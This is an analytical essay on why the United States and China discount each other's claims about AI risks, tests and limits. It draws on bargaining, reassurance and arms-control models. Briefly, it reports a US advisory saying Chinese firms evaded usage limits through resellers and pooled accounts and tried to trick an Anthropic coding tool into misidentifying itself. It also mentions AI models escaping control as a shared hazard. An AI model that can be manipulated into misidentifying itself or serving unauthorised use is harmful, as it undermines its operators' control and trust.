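# Trust deficits in international AI cooperation: risk disclosure, credible testing and participation

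## What states need to know about each other's AI

Cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) safety rests on what governments tell one another. A government may warn that a model can help attackers break into computer networks, publish a test result, report an accident, or promise that its companies will stay under some limit. Other governments can seldom see the evidence behind these statements. The statements concern the products of private companies, whereas in arms control a state mostly describes weapons it owns. Nearly all the companies with the strongest models are in two rival countries, the United States and China. Most other states build no such models and depend on what these two countries and their companies choose to tell them.

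### Models and measurements

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

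Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to these closed models. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run the model. British or American testers can therefore examine these models without permission, while a Chinese tester who wants to examine a closed American model has to use the company's service and accept its terms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

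An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. The score depends on the set-up as well as the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, and raised the cap on the computing power each agent could use. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the higher caps changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve, and even how fast the most advanced AI seemed to improve. Two honest testers can get different results from the same model if one puts more effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability.

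Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It appeals to lawmakers because developers can count it before anyone tests the model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and an earlier American framework set its threshold at 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

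Training compute has become less useful even as a filter. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act, and more compute reliably meant a stronger model. Much of developers' progress now comes from later stages of training and from distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, so an agreement with its threshold at 10^26 would have missed them.

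### Governments, companies and institutes

The US government under President Donald Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump cited new national security considerations but rejected "overly burdensome regulation", and the order's scheme for frontier models is voluntary. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Foreign governments therefore cannot tell exactly what the scheme covers.

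China's leaders have put AI-driven growth first, though they have begun to speak more concretely about catastrophic risk. They have traditionally preferred to discuss AI at the United Nations, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their main Chinese competitors are Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

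Several governments have also set up AI safety or security institutes, public bodies that work to reduce AI risks. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI and Britain's AISI both test models. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris, joins existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, into a network that represents China abroad. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in mid-2025, it did not test models itself, although several of its members did. Its leaders credibly claimed the government's support, but the exact relationship was unclear, so a foreign official cannot be sure how far an assurance from CnAISDA binds Beijing.

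An international network founded in November 2024 links the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and other governments. China was not a founding member. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue open to all its member states.

At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reported that the new terms cover exactly what US law already defined as AI, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. A foreign reader could therefore think an American proposal on "SI risks" concerns only machines that do not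 yet exist, when it may concern AI in general. Usage within the US is also inconsistent. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on the State Department's page about Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". The definition may also change, because Trump's order asks for draft legislation on it.

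### Where the United States and China stand

The newest comparisons put the best public Chinese models roughly six to nine months behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates of a lag of up to nine months. It also reported that in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months. Both figures are close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found for the period since 2023, when the lag was never less than four months or more than 14.

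The gap between Chinese and American models changes quickly. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Some of the later widening may be due to a change in measurement, since Artificial Analysis revised its method in the autumn and added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

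Other published figures look very different. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. These figures compare scores, whereas the other estimates measure time, and a lead of a few percent can still take months to make up. Time is the more useful measure for a government that wants to know whether it can slow down without falling behind, and by that measure the American lead is well documented. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

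### Four kinds of claim

A company's claim about AI usually goes to its own government before it reaches another government, so the first government may be vouching for something it has not seen. How believable the claim is depends a good deal on what it is about.

When a state claims to have found a danger, its audience is any government that would have to spend money or restrain its own companies in response. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses AI risks, concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, every government has less time to prepare than it thought. METR's evidence came from interviews with Anthropic's staff and from internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted much of it before publication. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development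 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the public learns about AI risks mainly from the companies themselves. Sometimes the alleged danger is the other side's conduct. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on the practice, and the American companies presumably hold the records that might settle the matter.

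Test results are easier to contest on the merits, at least for open-weight models, because a third country can download the weights and run its own test. It cannot do this for a closed model. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro model as roughly equal to current American models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI tested it and placed it nearer to GPT-5, about eight months behind the leaders, though almost level with them in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek and CAISI each had an interest in their own answer. Outsiders could repeat only the Chinese half of a July 2026 comparison in which British and American testers measured Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models that the testers did not name, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack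 ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

After an AI incident, the company or military unit that ran the system holds the logs, but the officials who need convincing are in another capital and may have only hours to react. Any warning channel between Washington and Beijing is meant to convince them in that time. Even the operator may not know at first whether a machine or a person caused the event. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes how an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew stayed with the first reading. A claim that nothing happened is even harder to support. When Anthropic postponed a training run in late 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that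 a security incident was not the reason, and no outsider could confirm it.

That postponement is also an example of a developer claiming to keep a limit. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. The company moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new model for research into more capable successors, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported. A software engineer's blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. The post concedes that something probably did move, because Anthropic had described a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Chinese officials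 would have to trust American securities law to find that reassuring.

A limit can also restrain very little even when it is kept. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model 0.902, yet on a general index of capability GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149, according to IT之家, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A rival who will hold back only if the other side does has to believe both that the other side is keeping the limit and that the limit restrains capability.

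### Trust, verification and confidence-building

Trusting another state means acting on a belief about it, while verification means checking another party's actions or statements. In practice, verification still depends on trust. METR checked Anthropic's data, but everyone else has to trust METR without seeing the redacted parts of its report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. An arrangement that promises "verified" claims should therefore specify who does the checking and who may see the evidence. Some claims also can't be verified in time to act on them. A government told of a spreading incident has to decide what to do before it can inspect any logs.

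A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice, meant to reduce misreading between rivals. The idea comes from the Cold War. Shoker and colleagues, who wrote up a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, list older examples: direct lines between capitals for nuclear crises, foreign observers at military exercises, rules for how rival navies behave at sea, and the exchange of data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe. For AI, the workshop participants proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and their risks, labels showing where content came from, joint testing and crisis exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. Companies can carry out many of these measures themselves, which is important when they are the ones holding the evidence.

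Such measures are easier to negotiate than treaties, and states can start small and drop what fails. Shoker and colleagues add that research into making AI models safer is largely separate from research into making them stronger, so rivals can share the former and keep the latter to themselves. Events since 2023 suggest that the separation is incomplete. McCandlish justified the redactions partly on grounds of commercial secrecy and partly because describing what is speeding up Anthropic's research, which is the evidence of the risk, would also show others how to speed up theirs.

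A measure also works only if both sides want to use it. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, US defense secretary Lloyd Austin called on an existing hotline, and the Chinese military refused to answer. Some researchers attributed the refusal to a view within the Chinese military that transparency is a disadvantage, while another attributed it to officers' fear of being blamed for a mistake.

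## Why rival states discount each other's claims

The two explanations for the unanswered hotline call of 2023 require different remedies, and the lack of an answer is consistent with both. If Chinese officers see transparency as a disadvantage, a better telephone line will not help, and the two governments need to agree on what a call may reveal. If the officers feared blame for a mistake, their superiors can authorise them in advance to answer.

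A state may discount a rival's claims about AI for different reasons. A Chinese official who dismisses an American warning may think it is false, or may believe it but expect American companies to take advantage of any Chinese restraint. Or the official may want to check the warning but find that China would have to open its own laboratories in return. More evidence addresses only the doubt about whether the warning is true. Political scientists have studied these causes of distrust mainly in war and arms control, where the record is much longer.

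### Incentives to misrepresent

War is costly for both sides, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they sometimes fail to. One of his two main answers is that leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and can gain by misrepresenting it.

He shows the effect with a simple bargaining game. State A decides how much to demand of state B without knowing how willing B is to fight. Before A decides, B can announce anything it likes without penalty. If A demanded less after a tough announcement, B would make one whether or not it was willing to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. So A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent.

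This result holds only if states face no penalty for false claims. Fearon notes that it weakens when states meet often enough in similar situations to build a reputation. The United States and China have had little chance to do so on AI. Their first official dialogue on the subject took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University.

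States may discount a rival's warning even when it is true. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia had reason to bluff. Three days earlier Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Germany's chancellor, meanwhile, was hiding how firmly Berlin backed Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

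States also have reasons to hide strength. In February 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly have corrected the Russian view by explaining its plans, because revealing them would have made them less effective.

Governments can gain by misrepresenting both the risks of AI and their own position. A government that is behind gains if the leader slows down, so it would call AI dangerous whether or not it believed that. A government that is ahead may want its rivals to think they cannot catch up and its own legislature to think the lead is alarmingly small. By Fearon's logic, readers should give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged behind, which suited the American government. It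 also found that the model was almost level in mathematics, and this finding is easier to believe because it did not suit the government.

A sender can also make a statement costly. Fearon lists five common ways to do this in a crisis, including mobilising troops, signing an alliance treaty and making a public pledge that voters would punish a leader for breaking. Such a signal is informative only if a less resolved or less capable state would not want to send it. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, but a company that planned to speed up later might have accepted the same delay. Costly signals can also be dangerous, because a state may risk war to prove that it means what it says.

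Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem. Two states may agree on all the facts and still fail to make a deal, because one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both answers to AI and argues that commitment problems are the greater danger in the period before one state builds superintelligence. If that is right, honest reports about today's models will reassure a rival only a little, since the rival fears how the leading state will behave once it is far ahead.

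Some disagreements involve no deceit. Fearon observes that military analysts with the same information may reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, but he treats this as a limit on rationality and sets it aside. The problem needs more attention in AI, where test results depend heavily on how testers elicit a model's capabilities. Even honest testers need to agree on a method before exchanging data can settle a disagreement.

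### Mistrust between states that both prefer restraint

Two states may fail to cooperate because they distrust each other, even if each would rather return the other's cooperation than exploit it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) studies when such states can reassure each other with costly signals.

An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence a state might need that its rival will show restraint. Suppose a state gains 4 if both sides restrain their AI programmes, loses 6 if it restrains alone, gains 2 if it races alone, and gets 0 if both race. Let *p* be the probability, in its view, that the other side will restrain. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2*p*, so restraint is better only when *p* is above 0.75. Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states in this example, but a state that puts *p* at 0.5 will race.

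Now the rival's government publishes a favourable report on its own compliance. An honest state would produce such a report 95 percent of the time and a dishonest one 80 percent of the time. If the state began with a belief of 0.5 that its rival is honest, Bayes' rule raises that belief to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 0.54, and the state still races. Suppose instead that the rival passes a check that an honest state passes 95 percent of the time and a dishonest one only 20 percent. The belief rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 0.83, and the state shows restraint.

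An honest state is equally likely to pass under either kind of evidence, and the two differ only in how often a dishonest state passes. To raise the belief that a state is honest from 0.5 to 0.75, the honest pass rate has to be three times the dishonest one, so a useful check must catch a dishonest state at least 68 percent of the time. Seven favourable reports of the weak kind would also be enough if they were independent, which reports from a single ministry are not. If the belief starts at 0.3, even the strong check raises it only to 0.67.

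Strong checks also carry a risk for honest states. An honest state fails the check 5 percent of the time, and a failure cuts the other side's belief in its honesty from 0.5 to about 0.06. A government that expects to keep its word may therefore refuse a test it considers unreliable, or ask for a second test before anyone draws conclusions.

Changing the payoffs can also change the outcome. If the loss from restraining alone falls from 6 to 1, perhaps because the state keeps the means to catch up quickly, the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.33. Even odds that the rival will hold back are then enough, and no report is needed. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 2, the state will race even when it is certain that the rival will hold back. Evidence about the rival cannot help in that case, and an agreement would have to make racing less attractive through rewards or penalties.

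Kydd's central result is that a costly signal can separate trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones only if the trustworthy states are more willing to take risks for mutual cooperation. The signal can then be a concession large enough to deter untrustworthy states but small enough that trustworthy ones will risk making it. Frontier AI is a hard case because a government that thinks a lead in AI would let it dominate its rivals might make a large early concession just to get them to relax.

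Offensive realists doubt that such signals work at all, because they think states must assume the worst about each other. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes test Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and report strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Their subjects were not governments, so the experiments support the mechanism but provide little evidence of how large a concession Washington or Beijing would have to make.

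### When proof itself does harm

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that building weapons, unlike resolve, is not inherently hard to observe, and that enough monitoring would make trust unnecessary. They argue that states rarely agree to such monitoring because of a transparency-security trade-off: information that proves compliance may also help a rival. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

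In their model one state can arm and the other can monitor it. Both would gain from a deal, because arming and the response to it are expensive. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success gives the cheater a conflict value of W, compared with V if the other side catches and punishes it. The left-hand side is what cheating puts at risk. S is the total value the deal saves for both sides. The cheater forfeits its reward when the new weapons appear or when the other side detects the attempt, which it does with probability τ. δ discounts the future.

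Inspections increase transparency, which makes cheating less attractive. They may also improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict at the inspected state's expense. If this shift is too large, the monitor will want to break the deal and use what it has learned. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that it becomes vulnerable to the monitor. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both conditions.

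Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspectors even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed that the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other states could therefore never be sure that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, and this uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

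Earlier scholars instead considered domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal only because the trade-off keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. In her 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible. Adversaries that used to rely on informal understandings may then hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that expected deception may take a calculated risk on an intensively monitored one.

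Applying the model to AI needs some care because Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, whereas an AI test can do both. Civilian use is another complication. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military use without giving up valuable civilian uses, and a frontier model is almost the extreme case. Inspectors checking what a company was training could learn methods that its competitors would pay a great deal for. This trade-off between verification and secrecy arises even within one country, as when Anthropic redacted parts of a report by METR, an assessor it had invited. AI may also be harder to verify than weapons for technical reasons, but states would face the trade-off even if every technical check worked perfectly.

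### Whether more information makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, rivals who know more about each other behave less carefully. Each of several teams has a capability set by chance and chooses a level of safety work from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise a disaster harms everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At full enmity, a team considers that outcome as bad as a disaster.

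In a model of two teams with full enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster rises as the teams know more about those capabilities. If neither team knows either capability, even its own, both choose full safety and the chance is zero. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public.

The last figure comes from close races. A leader that can see its rival's position can match its level of safety to its lead, so it takes every precaution with a lead of 1 or more and almost none with a lead of 0.1. Teams that don't know where they stand gain less by skipping precautions, because a little extra speed seldom decides a race that depends so much on luck.

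In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed one of the earlier model's strictest assumptions, that the higher score always wins. In their model, a higher score only makes victory more likely. They call a race decisive when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Rivals who learn about each other's capabilities compete less and take more care if they discover that they are far apart, but cut back on safety if they discover that they are close.

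Both models assume a single race with a winner, a direct trade-off between safety and speed, and a disaster that hits everyone. President Trump seems to share the first assumption. He said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). But AI companies sell competing products and often overtake one another, so the contest may be much less decisive. Some safety work also makes a model more useful, so it does not slow the company down.

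The models also cover only information about how strong each side is. They leave out information about shared dangers, such as a way AI models escape control, and the possibility that rivals could make an agreement and check it. They are a reason for caution about publishing precise comparisons of unreleased AI models when the two sides are closely matched, but a poor argument against telling a rival about a hazard or a safeguard.

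### American grievances

The sharpest American complaint of 2026 is about distillation. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. They also say that DeepSeek's famous training cost of 5.6 million dollars is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data it obtained through distillation.

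According to the agencies, the firms reach American models through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and share pools of premium accounts to get around usage limits. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

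Beijing called the US accusation against Chinese AI companies "groundless", The Straits Times reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The US agencies had already conceded that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, so the dispute is over unauthorised access and scale. American companies have also used one another's outputs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, Engadget reported in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

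The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models using American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek did update V3 later, so the agencies may be right about the activity but wrong about when it happened. Still, the error gives a Chinese reader who already doubts the accusation an easy reason to dismiss it.

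CISA's acting director warned that distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap" with American companies, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The warning fits Beijing's view of American motives because it concerns lost advantage rather than a safety question, such as whether a distilled model keeps the protections of the original.

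The remedies the agencies recommend may create new distrust. The agencies advise American companies to alter responses subtly when they suspect distillation, and companies may also move suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. A Chinese researcher testing an American model through an ordinary account would then have reason to doubt that it was the model other customers use, even if the company had done nothing to that account.

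American officials also doubt that Chinese firms are independent of the Chinese state. The agencies judged that the distillation campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government directed them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and American officials often cite it as a reason to treat a Chinese company's assurances as the government's. If a Chinese laboratory reports that its model passed a safety test, an American official may wonder whether the authorities would have let it report a failure.

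Chinese officials can make a similar argument about American companies, which share frontier models with their government under Trump's voluntary scheme involving the NSA. The cases differ because American companies can criticise their government and take it to court. But Chinese officials cannot easily tell what the companies have left out of their public statements about the relationship.

### Chinese grievances

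Export controls on chips are China's main complaint. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) that they upset Beijing "practically more than anything else right now other than maybe Taiwan". The United States has both tightened and loosened the controls within a year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

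On 16 November the same department released a rule on remote access. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Suppliers of covered chips now need a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to an estimate from TechCrunch cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements.

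The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It can apply to chips already in place if a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power, and smuggled chips a further 7 percent.

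The United States justifies the rule by saying that China was evading existing restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around those restrictions through third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, called China "our foremost enemy" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI.

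China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. In the Chinese state outlet Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the academic Chen Hong blamed the rule on domestic political pressure and rivalry between US departments. The same report cited Politico as saying that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed the rule through. Bessent had also announced the new AI dialogue with China in September, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably wonder whether he saw safety talks and chip controls as separate.

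Both Chinese ministries said that the rule broke an understanding between the two leaders. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials also complained, because Chinese rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly than they expected. The bargain had no published terms, so outsiders cannot tell who broke it first. Each side can sincerely accuse the other of cheating, and each will remember the episode when the other makes its next promise about AI.

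China also objects to the American call for a slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies slow down under outside supervision and eventually coordinate with China. In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. He asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

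The next day, a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Foreign readers easily confuse the ministry, which speaks officially, with the newspaper, which is state-owned but does not set policy. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, for example, attributed the newspaper's phrase to Xi himself.

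Beijing disputes the motive and terms of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan, but Chinese officials did not say that AI was safe. The head of the Ministry of State Security had just called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Under Amodei's plan, China would first lose access to chips and eventually slow down with the United States. To Beijing, that looks like a way to make an American lead permanent.

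Amodei thinks a slowdown will be possible only if the democracies have enough of a lead to slow down without falling behind, so he counts the chip controls that protect this lead as part of the case for safety. Race models partly support him, since a leader with a comfortable margin can take more care. But China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage and rely on a promise about how the leader will behave, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

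Two months later, the November rule restricted remote access, as Amodei had asked. Lawyers had long expected such a rule, so his essay may have had nothing to do with it. The sequence must still have strengthened the suspicion that American safety arguments come before new restrictions.

Chinese scholars who favour cooperation share part of the official view. Xiao Qian, in the Tsinghua collection, asks Washington to stop treating China exclusively as a strategic rival in AI, because doing so leaves little room for work on common risks. She also warns that when mistrust is high, one government may mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries should see themselves as "co-risk bearers". He accepts that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems will be hard to achieve soon, and would start with less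 sensitive subjects.

Despite these grievances, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that China's official summary called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips. Beijing can evidently discuss AI safety separately from chips when it wants to. But the summary is not evidence that Beijing would believe an American claim about AI, which is harder than holding a friendly meeting.

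### Finding the cause in a particular case

A designer can begin by asking whether the doubting government would act on the claim if it had perfect evidence. If so, the problem is a lack of information. If not, the obstacle is what the government stands to lose or could gain by cheating, and better tests will not help. China's objection to the chip rule is of the second kind, since the two governments largely agree on what the rule does.

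A state that refuses to open its records may be hiding a violation, but Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s shows that an innocent state may also refuse. Offering to let the state show its evidence to a neutral third party, or reveal only a yes-or-no answer, helps to tell the two apart. A state worried about its secrets should prefer this to full inspection, while one hiding a violation gains little from it.

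Most disputes have several causes. In the distillation case, the two sides disagree about facts that account records might settle. American companies may be unwilling to show those records because Chinese firms could learn from them how the companies detect distillation. Even if both governments agreed on what happened, Chinese firms would still have a strong commercial reason to continue. An arrangement that addressed only the factual disagreement would leave the other two problems in place.

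| Cause of distrust | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker gains from the claim whether or not it is true | A dishonest government would have made the same statement | Evidence or costly steps that a dishonest government could not easily copy |
| Each side prefers mutual restraint but doubts the other | Each would hold back if it were sure of the other | Small reciprocal steps, checks that dishonest states usually fail, and protection for whoever goes first |
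| One side would gain by cheating | It would race even if it were certain of the other's restraint | Rewards for compliance and penalties for violations, with a good chance of detection |
| The leader cannot bind its future conduct | The weaker side accepts the facts but fears what will follow | Concessions in stages, with each side keeping some means of response |
| Proof would expose secrets | A state refuses inspection even though it would benefit from being believed | Checks that reveal only the answer, or limits on things that outsiders can already observe |
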